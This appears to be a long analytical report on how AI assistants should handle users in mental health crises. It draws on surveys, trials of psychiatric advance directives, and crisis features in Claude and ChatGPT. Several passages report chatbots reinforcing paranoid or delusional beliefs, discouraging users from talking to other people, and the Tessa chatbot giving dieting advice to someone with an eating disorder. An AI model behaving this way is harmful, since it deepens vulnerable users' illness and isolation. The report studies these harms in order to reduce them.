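Participants' top choice overall was for the assistant to acknowledge the user and then show crisis resources, which ranked above showing the resources immediately. This is the most direct evidence in the four studies on whether an assistant should show a helpline at once or first acknowledge and ask. The number can follow the acknowledgement in the same reply, so somebody who closes the window after one message still sees it.

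Participants were most sharply divided over an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. An average would hide these strong, opposing preferences and make participants look mildly indifferent.

To compare groups of participants, the researchers scored how much each person favoured escalation. The score is the average rank of the three engagement replies minus the average rank of the three resource-or-handoff replies. Since 1 is the best rank, a positive score means that the person preferred resources or handoff. Scores can range from −3 to +3, with +3 meaning that the resource-or-handoff replies took the top three places.

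Suppose someone ranks "acknowledge, then show resources" first, the two replies that ask questions second and third, immediate resources fourth, handoff to a human fifth and "keep talking" last. The resource-or-handoff replies (ranks 1, 4 and 5) average 3.33, and the engagement replies (ranks 2, 3 and 6) average 3.67. The person's score is the difference, +0.33, which indicates a slight preference for escalation.

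The two averages always add up to 7, so the published scores also give the average ranks.

| Participants | Average rank of resources or handoff | Average rank of engagement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | 2.85 | 4.15 | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | 3.23 | 3.77 | +0.54 |
| Two or more risk markers | 3.47 | 3.54 | +0.07 |

People closer to a crisis wanted escalation less than people further away. The difference between those with and without suicidal thoughts is unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the score for people with two or more risk markers was about zero, which means that as a group they ranked the two kinds of reply almost equally. Some of them may have strongly favoured escalation while others strongly opposed it.

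The score measures the choice between referring a person and continuing to talk, so it also can't settle whether to acknowledge people before showing them resources. It counts "acknowledge, then show resources" and "show resources immediately" on the same side, so someone could swap those two replies without changing their score.

The survey has other limitations. The question was about what is appropriate for "someone", so participants may have answered as if advising a stranger. Varadarajan and colleagues don't define the risk markers. The people who had two or more markers probably overlap with those who had suicidal thoughts, so the last row is not a separate sample. Everyone was surveyed only once, so the study compared different people and could not track whether anyone's wishes changed as that person became more or less ill.

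### Suggesting a friend or a professional

The survey also asked what people did after talking to an AI. Participants whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds (plausible range 1.3 to 3.5 times) of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no clear link with contacting either a trusted person or a professional.

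Suggestions to turn to a friend, relative or peer were more closely linked to participants contacting a professional than suggestions to turn to a professional were. Most participants were already in care, so they may have learned nothing new from advice to seek it. Being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional.

These are people's own reports of the past year, and nobody checked them against chat records. A chatbot may also suggest calling a friend mainly to users who have mentioned one, and those users would be more likely to call anyway. Only an experiment that randomly varied whether the chatbot made the suggestion could show whether it makes a difference.

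The finding fits the written accounts, in which some people talked to a peer after using a chatbot and nobody called a helpline. But those accounts show why an assistant should ask who the person trusts before suggesting anyone. One participant had no support except a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. Another was not out as LGBTQ+ to family or friends and lived in a homophobic area. Telling either of them to talk to someone close could have made things worse.

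### People with psychosis and eating disorders

None of the four studies set out to recruit people with psychosis or an eating disorder. Purohit and Heuer excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Yoo and colleagues required a diagnosis of depression, though at least one participant also had bipolar disorder. Ajmani and colleagues did not explore delusions and say that such states may need a different method.

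Varadarajan and colleagues came closer to including people with schizophrenia or eating disorders. They searched Reddit communities about both conditions, but drew their themes from 230 posts in 16 other communities. Their survey was open to people with any diagnosis, so some respondents may have had these conditions, but they don't break down the answers by diagnosis.

One survey question is still relevant to psychosis. Of the participants, 46% said that an AI had reinforced an ungrounded, paranoid or unrealistic belief of theirs, and 60.9% of those said that it should not. But only people who have recovered, or who at least doubt the belief, can report this. Someone still convinced that strangers are tracking her would say that the chatbot had confirmed something true, so the answers leave out the views of people like her.

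A similar problem is likely with eating disorders. Someone who values the disorder may see a chatbot's diet advice as help, not as encouraging harmful behaviour. A survey that asks people to label the harm themselves will undercount it in both conditions. Researchers could instead show people specific replies and ask what each would lead them to do.

For now, a developer who bases rules for these users on the four studies is mostly applying the wishes of people with depression and anxiety. Some of those wishes, such as not wanting stock replies, probably apply to people with other conditions, but others may not. A depressed person who thinks they are worthless may welcome respectful pushback, while a person with a firm delusion may take it as proof that the assistant is part of a plot against them.

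### Asking during, soon after and long after a crisis

All four studies asked people to recall a past situation, imagine one, or both. Ajmani and colleagues set no limit on how long ago the crisis had been. The survey covered the past twelve months, so its results would give the same weight to a participant who had been suicidal the night before as to one who had been suicidal eleven months earlier.

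| When researchers ask | What they gain | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| During the crisis | The person's reaction to a reply while they need it | Adding to distress, invalid consent, and answers that may change within hours |
| Days or weeks later | Details that are still fresh, from someone who can often reflect on them | Asking people who are still ill or could soon relapse |
| Months or years later | A view of what helped in the end | Faded details, hindsight, and the absence of people who died or don't want to look back |

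Kleiman found that suicidal thinking can shift markedly within hours, and a person's wishes about a helpline could shift as well. A rating given during a crisis may not reflect what the person wants a few hours later.

After a crisis, people know how things turned out, which helps them judge what was useful but also affects how they remember it. Someone who got through the night may credit the chatbot even if sleep or a friend's phone call did more. Asking for the most memorable conversation, as Ajmani and colleagues did, makes this problem worse because people remember the unusually good and bad ones.

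Recovery can also change how people think they should have been treated, as it did for many of the young women with anorexia who had resisted compulsory treatment. A formerly suicidal person might become grateful that an assistant insisted on human help, or might stay angry about it for years. The four studies can't show which is more common, because none includes responses from the same people at different times.

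A fairly simple study could test whether people's preferences change over time. Researchers could ask people to rank Varadarajan and colleagues' six replies during a hospital stay, a month after they leave and a year later. If the rankings stay much the same, developers can ask people at whichever time is safest. If the rankings change, someone has to decide which one to follow, unless the person has already settled that in an advance statement.

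### Preferences that change with use

The product people are judging can also change what they want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between discussing a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person to one or the other regardless of their choice. After five minutes of text chat, participants chose again for the future. The main analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one with GPT-4o and the other with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

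Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared whether people had first wanted a human or the AI.

Most of the gap between the two groups came from people who moved towards humans after talking to one. Going by the group sizes, about 68% of those assigned to the AI had chosen it beforehand, so their overall preference barely moved after five minutes with it. Among those assigned to a human, about 62% had first chosen the AI.

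They also found the human less judgemental than they had expected. People who had wanted the AI but got a human rated the conversation about as highly as people who had wanted a human. This is mildly encouraging for escalation, because it suggests that some reluctance to talk to a person fades once the conversation starts. However, the participants were not in crisis, and the stranger they talked to could not send the police.

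The longer study gives stronger evidence that using AI draws people towards it. Shi and colleagues used the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with and whether they would choose a human. They could choose both.

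In the group that discussed personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. In the group that discussed impersonal topics, neither share changed much. Both groups used the same product for the same four weeks, so the difference comes from what they talked about. These are stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues did not track whether anyone confided less in friends.

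The participants were ordinary internet users rather than people with recent mental health problems. The result still complicates all four studies of lived experience, because they all recruited people who had used chatbots, and three required participants to have used them for support. If confiding in an AI makes people want to do it again, their past use partly explains their wish to keep talking to it. A company that surveys its most frequent users and then builds what they ask for could strengthen the preference it is trying to measure.

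This may explain part of the falling escalation score. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported relying on AI more and being more attached to it than people without them. Better treatment does not explain the difference, since two thirds of those with active suicidal thoughts had experienced at least one harmful behaviour, such as an AI discouraging them from talking to others, compared with 44.1% of those without.

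### Why people closer to a crisis may want less escalation

The falling score may reflect experience of bad care. People who have been suicidal are more likely to have called a crisis line, waited in an emergency department or spent time on a locked ward. They may rank a handoff low because they remember a bad experience, while people who have never been suicidal may imagine a kind person answering the phone. This would fit with the finding that a fifth of participants were afraid to tell a professional.

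If this is right, the score is useful information about crisis services. The developer should find out what happens to users who follow a referral, tell users plainly who will answer and whether that person might send the police, and offer more than one kind of help. Withholding the phone number would not solve the problem, since even the people closest to a crisis did not, as a group, reject resources.

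But the survey offers limited support for this reading. Only 5.9% of participants gave distrust or fear of the system as their main reason for using AI. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants about hospital stays, but not how staff had treated them or whether they had ever called a helpline.

The score may instead be an effect of the illness. Hopelessness can make every offer of help look useless. Someone who feels like a burden to their family may expect to be a burden to a helpline volunteer too. A person who partly wants to die may also rank a reply low because it could stop them. They might judge it quite differently a month later, and a developer that followed their earlier ranking would be acting on a preference caused by the crisis, against the person's interests.

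The survey grouped people by whether they had had suicidal thoughts at any time in the past year, so some of them had probably recovered by the time they answered. If those people also scored low, current illness can't fully explain the low scores. Varadarajan and colleagues also measured distress over the past 30 days, so they could compare participants who were still very distressed with those who had suicidal thoughts earlier in the year but were now well.

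If the illness lowers the score, people who have recovered should rank the replies about the same way as people who were never suicidal. If bad care lowers it, the score should stay low after recovery, mainly among people who were treated badly by a helpline or hospital. Both causes could affect the same person, who may have good reasons to fear a hospital and also be too hopeless to imagine that the next one might be better.

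## Instructions a person gives when well for use when ill

Psychiatric patients whose wishes change between illness and recovery can write an advance statement while well to decide for themselves which wishes should count. Researchers have tested these statements in large trials, and some now propose giving them to AI assistants.

### Directives, joint crisis plans and self-binding

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person lists treatments they would want or refuse if they lost decision-making capacity, and may name someone to speak for them. A joint crisis plan has similar contents, but the person negotiates it with their treatment team. In a self-binding directive, the person agrees in advance to hospital admission or treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. Self-binding directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero of the *Odyssey*, who had his crew tie him to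 the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them.

The table follows the distinctions in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study.

| | Advance directive | Joint crisis plan | Self-binding directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | The person, alone if they wish | The person and a member of the treatment team | The person and a member of the treatment team |
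| When it applies | When the person has lost capacity | In an emergency, when the person may be unable to express clear views | In the circumstances it describes |
| Can it authorise treatment against the person's will? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the person revoke it during the episode? | Often | Often | No |

Quenum (2026) notes in *Whose voice is heard?* that authors use these names inconsistently and that the documents' legal force varies widely between countries.

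| Place | Legal force of a directive | When clinicians may depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Binding if valid and applicable | During compulsory treatment under the Mental Health Act, though a valid refusal of electroconvulsive therapy still stands |
| Germany | Binding if valid and applicable | Mainly if it is invalid or doesn't fit the situation, or under emergency or compulsory treatment law |
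| France | No specific law | During compulsory care, though they must consult the patient's health care proxy |
| Victoria, Australia | Clinicians must consider it | If the psychiatrist finds it clinically inappropriate or impracticable |

Swiss doctors must generally follow a directive unless they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's "free will or current wishes", according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. If a patient seems to have changed their mind, doctors may therefore not have to follow the directive. A self-binding directive is meant to prevent this.

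The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). A three-country comparison with the same main title lists the law's conditions. The person must be at least 16 and write the directive with the professional treating them, and an independent physician must confirm that they have capacity. The directive must specify when compulsory treatment should start, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. Getting legal authorisation to act on it can take more than four weeks, and a manic person may spend their savings in that time.

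### Why two trials disagree

Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues tested joint crisis plans with 569 people in England in the CRIMSON trial (*Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, 2013). *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment* (Barrett, Waheed and colleagues, 2013) describes the two meetings that each person in the intervention group could attend. At the first, a nurse explained the idea and went through a menu of things the plan might include. At the second, at least a week later, the person, their psychiatrist, their care coordinator and the nurse agreed on the final text. The person could bring a friend or relative to this meeting. The nurse offered to update the plan after nine months.

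The plans had no significant effect on compulsory admissions, meaning admissions to a psychiatric hospital against the patient's will. Relationships between patients and clinicians improved slightly.

In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) report a better result in France. They offered participants an advance directive form for recording treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping, along with help from a peer worker. Peer workers have experienced mental distress and psychiatric services, and are trained to support others. Participants chose where to meet, had as many meetings as they needed, and could ask the peer worker to come with them when they showed the directive to their psychiatrist.

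| | CRIMSON | French trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 569 people with relapsing psychotic illness, in hospital at some point in the past two years | 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I or schizoaffective disorder, compulsorily admitted in the past year |
| Follow-up | 18 months | 12 months |
| Compulsory admission, intervention group | 18% | 27.0% |
| Compulsory admission, control group | 20% | 39.9% |
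| Odds ratio (plausible range) | 0.90 (0.58 to 1.39) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.92) |

One explanation is that English clinicians didn't really take part. Thornicroft and colleagues found signs that some sites had not fully carried out the plans, and that teams had merged the meetings with routine reviews that did not actively take up patients' preferences. An earlier, smaller English trial had reduced compulsory detention from 27% to 13%. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference between the trials mainly to clinicians' greater commitment in the earlier one, where most of the local teams already knew the senior nurse who ran the meetings. This is plausible, but neither trial tested it by varying how committed the clinicians were.

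The control groups also differed. English patients were already supposed to have a written crisis plan as part of normal care, whereas only 7.1% of the French control group wrote a directive. The trials' results also conflict less than they appear to, because their plausible ranges overlap and both are compatible with a modest benefit. Tinland and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of five earlier trials, including CRIMSON, in which advance statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25%.

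The French directives probably didn't reduce compulsory admissions mainly because staff followed them. At the control group's rate, about 78 of the 196 people in the intervention group would have had a compulsory admission, but only 53 did, which is 25 fewer. Participants used their directives in a crisis in only 29 cases, and staff complied in 22. Even if compliance had prevented a compulsory admission in all 22 cases, it would not quite account for the difference.

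Some of the benefit may have come from talking to a peer worker about what goes wrong and what helps, so a company that copies the document into a settings page but leaves out the conversation may lose much of that benefit. Participants were only slightly less likely to go into hospital at all (35.7% against 39.9%), so perhaps more of them accepted admission before anyone forced it on them. The psychiatrists also knew who was in which group, which could have influenced their decisions.

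### Digital advance statements

Staff may not know about a patient's paper directive during a crisis, a problem that software could fix. In the French trial, staff learned of a directive only if the patient, a companion or an informed caregiver mentioned it. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* argues that helpers and training can get more directives written but can't ensure that staff have access to them in a crisis, so it proposes digital versions. An AI assistant could have access to the directive whenever the person who wrote it was using the assistant.

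In 2025 the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues proposed this for people prone to psychosis in the preprint *Delusions by design?*. They had studied news reports of people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. The person would write instructions for the assistant while well, ideally with a clinician. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, describes what these might contain:

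- themes that have appeared in the person's earlier delusions
- early warning signs in their thinking, mood and behaviour
- permission for the assistant to "gently intervene" if those patterns return
- a message from the person to themselves, for the assistant to show when they seem unsure what is real

Suppose someone's last episode began with the idea that number plates carried messages for them. An assistant that didn't know this might treat a question about number plates as a puzzle and help look for patterns. If the person had listed the idea as a warning sign in a note written while well, the assistant could mention that, ask how they have been sleeping and show them the note. They may accept it more easily than a warning from a company because they will recognise their own words. It could also backfire if they decide that someone has forged it.

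The preprint also proposes regular check-ins and safeguards for escalation. A later abstract, *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), adds that clinical teams should routinely ask patients about their use of AI. These are still proposals, and the preprint calls for trials and for service users to help with the design. The trials of paper plans are only indirect evidence, since they measured hospital admissions and not what happens in a conversation.

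### What Claude and ChatGPT offer

When a conversation with Claude touches on suicide, self-harm or distress, a banner may offer a safety plan alongside helplines, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. The plan is a short personal guide for moments when suicidal thoughts return. Users make it on the website of Koko, the nonprofit that tested GPT-3 drafts in 2022. The plan takes about five minutes to write and covers warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make one's surroundings safer. Anthropic recommends writing it when "feeling a little steadier".

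The plan is an advance statement, but it is addressed to the user. Koko's tool is anonymous and needs no account, and Koko can't see the user's conversations with Claude. This protects privacy well, but it also means Claude can't act on the plan unless the user pastes it into a chat.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 7 May a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult whom the company may notify if the user seems at serious risk of suicide. The person named has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds signs of such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no transcript.

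The feature is now available in most countries to adults with personal accounts, but not in workplace or school workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that it didn't yet work in voice conversations. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about the feature, and neither did a colleague who set up a new account. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

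Some people with lived experience had asked for something similar. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with peer support group members who had been suicidal, and they wanted to choose a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up, because they often believe they are a burden to others. Most people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey had turned to AI partly to avoid burdening someone, so the feature may not reach many of the users who most need a contact.

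### Three instructions from a man with bipolar disorder

Neither product lets a person write a full advance statement and have the company act on it. If one did, a man with bipolar disorder might use it after two manic episodes. During the second, he resigned from a job he liked. While well, he writes three instructions.

| Instruction | What the system has to detect | What the assistant does | If he revokes it mid-episode |
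|---|---|---|---|
| If I write to you after 2 a.m. three nights in a row, ask about my sleep and show me my note | The times of his messages across conversations | Asks how long he has slept and shows the note | Stops asking |
| If I say I want to die, ask what has happened, and give me the crisis line in the same reply | A direct or indirect mention of suicide | Acknowledges what he wrote, asks one question and gives the number | Returns to the standard reply, which also includes a number |
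| If I seem manic, don't help me resign or spend my savings for 48 hours, even if I tell you to | The late nights, plus a request to resign or spend | Reminds him of the instruction and offers to keep his draft | Keeps to the instruction until the 48 hours are over |

Detecting mania is the hardest part of following such instructions. An assistant can easily count late-night messages, but the person sending them may be travelling or looking after a baby. Resigning from a job can also be a warning sign, but plenty of people resign for good reasons. Mania and psychosis also tend to build up gradually. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that simulated users expressed subtly than ones they stated outright.

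His statement makes detection easier, however, because it identifies him as someone at risk. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches four in five manic weeks and wrongly flags one in twenty other weeks. If he is manic for three weeks a year, it will flag two or three of those weeks and two or three others, so about half its alarms will be correct. If the same detector ran on all users, only about one alarm in ninety would be correct, based on OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A check could therefore be reasonable for him even if it would annoy almost everyone else.

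On the fourth night he writes that he has never felt better, that his wife pressured him into those rules, and that he wants them gone. This may be a symptom of mania, or it may be true. A clinician could assess his capacity to decide. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes self-binding directives that clinicians could enforce only after such an assessment, using signs of incapacity listed in the directive. An assistant can't assess capacity reliably from a chat window.

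The assistant can still consider which mistake would be worse. If it stops asking about his sleep, he loses a reminder. If it wrongly refuses to help with a resignation letter, he waits two days or writes the letter himself. If it wrongly helps, he may lose his job again. A short delay is therefore defensible for the letter but unnecessary for the questions about sleep. The Dutch requirements also suggest that the instruction should state when it starts and ends, and that he should be able to delete it immediately whenever the warning signs are absent.

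Self-binding is also much less coercive with an AI assistant than in a hospital. He has agreed that one assistant will decline one task, and he can open a different chatbot. That makes the instruction easier to justify but less effective. An instruction to alert his sister would need more care, because nobody can take back a message once she has read it.

OpenAI lets users remove their trusted contact at any time, including during a crisis. According to OpenAI's setup instructions, the contact then receives a brief notice, so a sister who gets one at 3 a.m. may well call. The feature would not help with the man's mania in any case, because only signs of suicide risk trigger an alert.

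### Whether the earlier wish should win

The argument for following his instruction about resigning goes roughly like this:

1. While well, he has the capacity to decide how he wants to be treated, and he knows from experience what mania does to his judgement.
2. During an episode, he may lack the capacity to decide about his job or savings.
3. The assistant has to follow something, whether his earlier instruction, his present demand or the developer's standard rule.
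4. A decision he made with capacity has more authority than one he makes without it, and the standard rule takes no account of his history.
5. So while he lacks capacity, the assistant should follow the earlier instruction.

The conclusion applies only while he lacks capacity, which raises a dilemma for self-binding in general. If a patient lacks capacity, clinicians may already be able to treat them without a contract, and if the patient has capacity, the contract overrules a valid decision. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* starts from the view that compulsory care is justified mainly when patients can't decide for themselves. But the man at his laptop has nobody there to protect him. Without his instruction, the assistant would most likely write the letter, so the instruction makes a difference even if he lacks capacity.

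The first premise can also fail. Someone who has had only one episode may guess wrongly about the next. Quenum warns that a professional who helps write a directive may unduly influence it, and a spouse can do the same. The man's complaint about his wife might be fair, so he has reason to write the statement with a peer worker, as in France, and to confirm it some weeks later.

A deeper objection is that the man at 3 a.m. also has plans and feelings, and has to live under rules that someone else, in a sense, made for him. Some ethicists argue that severe illness can change people so much that the earlier self has no right to bind the later one. But if he resigns, the man who recovers will have no job, so he has good reason to want a say. A 48-hour delay gives weight to both, since the manic man can still resign if he still wants to two days later.

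Many people directly affected seem untroubled by the objection. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites research in three European countries in which stakeholders voiced few or no worries that a person's past and present selves might not be the same. For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Most of those who explained their views supported self-binding, typically because their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. But people usually answer such surveys when they are fairly well, so researchers have heard little from them while they are ill.

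The argument also suits some conditions better than others. People with bipolar disorder often have clear periods of wellness in which they can write a statement. A woman who has valued her anorexia for ten years may have no such period, and it may be impossible to say which of her wishes counts as the earlier, healthier one.

Privacy is a more practical problem. A statement that lists someone's delusions is highly sensitive, and a partner, a hacker or a court may get into the account that holds it. The man can reduce the risk by leaving out his diagnosis, because the assistant needs only the warning signs and how to respond to them. Anyone with insomnia could write "Ask about my sleep if I write after 2 a.m." The line about mania and his savings reveals more, and he may decide that the protection it offers isn't worth the risk to his privacy.

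### From individual statements to a general rule

His instruction about suicide settles whether an assistant should show him a helpline at once or ask first. Someone who fears the police could choose differently from someone who wants the number immediately. A developer might reasonably let people change the order and wording of the reply, or name a service they trust, but not remove every way to get help, because people can't easily foresee when they would want it.

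Most users will never write a statement. Only 54.6% of the French intervention group completed one, even though they were offered a peer worker. The developer still needs a rule for everyone else, and could look for it in the statements it has, if the people who wrote them agree. Researchers have pooled crisis plans before. *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness* examined 221 completed plans from CRIMSON for treatments that patients refused in advance.

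Pooled statements would have an advantage over most surveys, because people write them about their own future and expect someone to act on them. But the man's instruction has authority over his own conversations because he wrote it. Pooled with a thousand others and applied to a stranger, it is only evidence of what people like him tend to want. That evidence also comes from people who know they have a condition, have come through at least one episode and trust the company enough to disclose it. Someone in a first psychotic episode differs from them in all these ways.

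Suppose 60% of the statements asked for a question before the number and 40% asked for the number first. A single rule that followed the majority would give the people who wrote the other 40% the reply they had asked not to get. The developer could instead make the majority's preference the default and let users choose the other during setup, much as the CRIMSON nurses worked from a menu. Where people hold strong, opposite views, as Varadarajan and colleagues' participants did about being connected to a human, the developer would do better to ask each user than to look for a general rule.

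## Lived-experience advisory boards

An advisory board of people with lived experience can turn conflicting answers into advice a developer can use. Unlike survey respondents, its members can react to a draft, ask why the company rejected their last suggestion, and raise problems nobody asked about.

Sophia Wilkinson, who manages public involvement at the University of Oxford, stresses in the Bennett Institute's *Creating a new patient and public involvement (PPI) group* (2026) that board members are advisers, not research subjects. In Britain, researchers don't normally need ethics committee approval to ask advisers for their views. The organisation running the board therefore has to look after members itself, for instance by letting them skip a meeting about suicide without explaining why.

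### Recruitment, pay and access

Wilkinson's team wanted about 12 people to advise on a project that will let researchers study the records of NHS Talking Therapies, a psychological treatment service for adults. The team looked for people who had used the service and who reflected the range of its users, including some who had never been involved in health research. Without that effort, a board can easily fill up with people who already sit on other boards.

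A term of about two years gives members time to learn how an assistant works, and replacing a few members at a time keeps that knowledge on the board. Because crises can recur, a member who becomes ill should be able to step back for a few months without losing their seat.

British health research funders have commonly paid public advisers around £25 an hour. An unpaid board would mostly attract people who can afford to work for free. But fees can affect a member's welfare benefits, and a member who relies on the fees may hesitate to annoy the company. It would help if an independent charity made the payments and decided who stays on the board.

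Board members' influence depends largely on what they see and when. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down its chatbot Tessa after Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that it had given her dieting advice. Tessa was already open to the public when she tried it. A board member with her experience might have found the problem earlier, but would have needed access to the chatbot and its updates, because the firm that ran Tessa had added generative AI to an older, scripted version.

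A board advising on an AI assistant would find it useful to see draft rules, sample replies, failure rates and complaints with the names removed. If it sees these a week before launch, it can improve some wording, but joining while the company is still deciding what to build lets it object to the whole idea.

Most boards can only advise. A company could also let its board delay a launch, or publish advice that the company has rejected. Publishing is the easier power to grant because the company still makes the decision, although it then has to defend it.

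Members who discuss suicide also need some preparation and support. Roberts (2026), whose research in Australia included more than 40 interviews, concludes that inviting people to take part is not enough to make their involvement safe or meaningful. She found little practical guidance on how to involve people well. Webb (2024), in *Involving Young People With Lived and Living Experience of Suicide*, developed guidelines for research teams through a Delphi study, which identifies proposals that a group of experts can agree on. According to the National Elf Service, the researchers based the proposals on published studies and interviews with young people.

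### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban renewal, published a "ladder" of citizen participation with eight rungs. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people may get a hearing but can't make anyone act on what they say. Citizens share or hold power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

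The table applies six of the rungs to the question of when an assistant should show a helpline number.

| Rung | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Informing | Tells the board that the assistant will show the number at once |
| Consultation | Asks the board which reply it prefers, then decides alone |
| Placation | Gives two hand-picked members seats on a safety committee that can outvote them |
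| Partnership | Negotiates the rule with the board and changes it only by agreement |
| Delegated power | Lets the board decide the order and wording of the reply |
| Citizen control | Hands the whole service over to an organisation run by people with lived experience |

Arnstein's "therapy" rung covers programmes in which officials treat people's complaints as something to cure in them. A company could do this to a lived-experience board by taking a member's anger about helplines as a sign of illness.

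Giving a board more power isn't always better. If a board made a bad decision about suicidal users, most of the people harmed would have had no say in choosing the board, and the company would still be legally responsible. I think partnership suits decisions about the order and wording of a reply, which members know a great deal about. Consultation seems enough for questions such as how many false alarms to accept from a detector, which depend more on data that only the company has.

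### Three boards in digital mental health

gameChange is a virtual-reality therapy for people with psychosis who find it hard to go out. Wearing a headset, they practise being in everyday places such as a café, a bus and a doctor's waiting room, while a virtual coach guides them. The McPin Foundation, a British mental health research charity, ran a lived-experience advisory panel for the project. Patients also attended design workshops, where they helped to develop the scenes. Later, researchers who had mental health problems themselves interviewed 20 people from the trial about what the therapy had been like.

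Daniel Freeman and colleagues reported the trial in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2022. It included 346 patients, and after six weeks those offered the therapy avoided everyday situations slightly less than those who had only usual care. People with the most severe avoidance benefited most. But the trial compared the therapy with usual care, not with a version designed without patients, so it can't show how much the panel or the workshops contributed.

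The patient advisory board of RADAR-MDD helped design the study, which followed 623 people with recurrent depression in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands, using wristbands and phone apps to look for signs of relapse. According to the study's 2019 protocol, by Faith Matcham and colleagues, board members helped choose what to measure and when, advised on keeping participants engaged, and worked on the plan for analysing the data. Board representatives also co-authored the protocol. The board's role was somewhere near partnership, though the protocol doesn't describe what the researchers would have done without the board.

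A third board has published advice about AI, this one at CAPES, a suicide prevention research centre at UMass Chan Medical School in the United States. Its tip sheet, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026), is for researchers who are developing AI tools or seeking funding for them. It lists the board and eight named people as authors.

The board wants an AI tool to offer support and resources to anyone who shares suicidal thoughts. It also suggests a banner or a link at the foot of the screen that users can see without mentioning suicide. The reply itself could then begin by acknowledging the person, as with Anthropic's crisis banner. But a permanent link is easy to overlook, so it may not be enough for someone in immediate danger.

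The board is firmer about emergency services. It opposes sending an ambulance or the police on the basis of an AI's judgment that someone is at risk, because AI can't assess acute suicide risk accurately. Its other advice to developers includes building in breaks, not giving the AI a name, and not sending daily reminders to use it.

The tip sheet's warning that AI mostly uses information from the same day or the previous few hours is out of date for some assistants, which now draw on much older conversations. A developer could have corrected this in a meeting, and the board recommends that AI specialists work with mental health experts and people with lived experience. There is no public sign yet that a company has changed an assistant because of the tip sheet.

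### Whether involvement improves research

The best evidence concerns recruitment. In a 2018 meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, Joanna Crocker and colleagues pooled 19 studies of whether involving patients or the public led more people to join clinical trials. Involvement raised the odds of joining by 16%, with a plausible range of 1% to 34%. If 30 in 100 invited people would join without it, about 33 would join with it.

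The effect looked much larger when the people involved had experience of the condition under study. Their involvement roughly tripled the odds of joining a trial, compared with a 7% increase for other kinds of involvement. But this comparison was exploratory, and some projects had changed other things at the same time, so involvement may not explain the whole increase. Crocker and colleagues could not tell whether involvement helped keep people in trials.

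In 2013 Liam Ennis and Til Wykes examined 374 studies in an English mental health research network and found that those with more patient involvement were more likely to meet their recruitment targets. This could be because patients improved the studies, or because well-organised teams are better at both involving patients and recruiting.

None of this shows that a board's advice makes a treatment work better, let alone that it improves an AI assistant's replies. A developer could test the effect on replies quite cheaply. Two teams would write replies to the same disclosures, only one of them with a board's advice, and new participants with lived experience would judge the replies without knowing which team wrote them. Clinicians could check both sets for safety.

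### OpenAI's Expert Council

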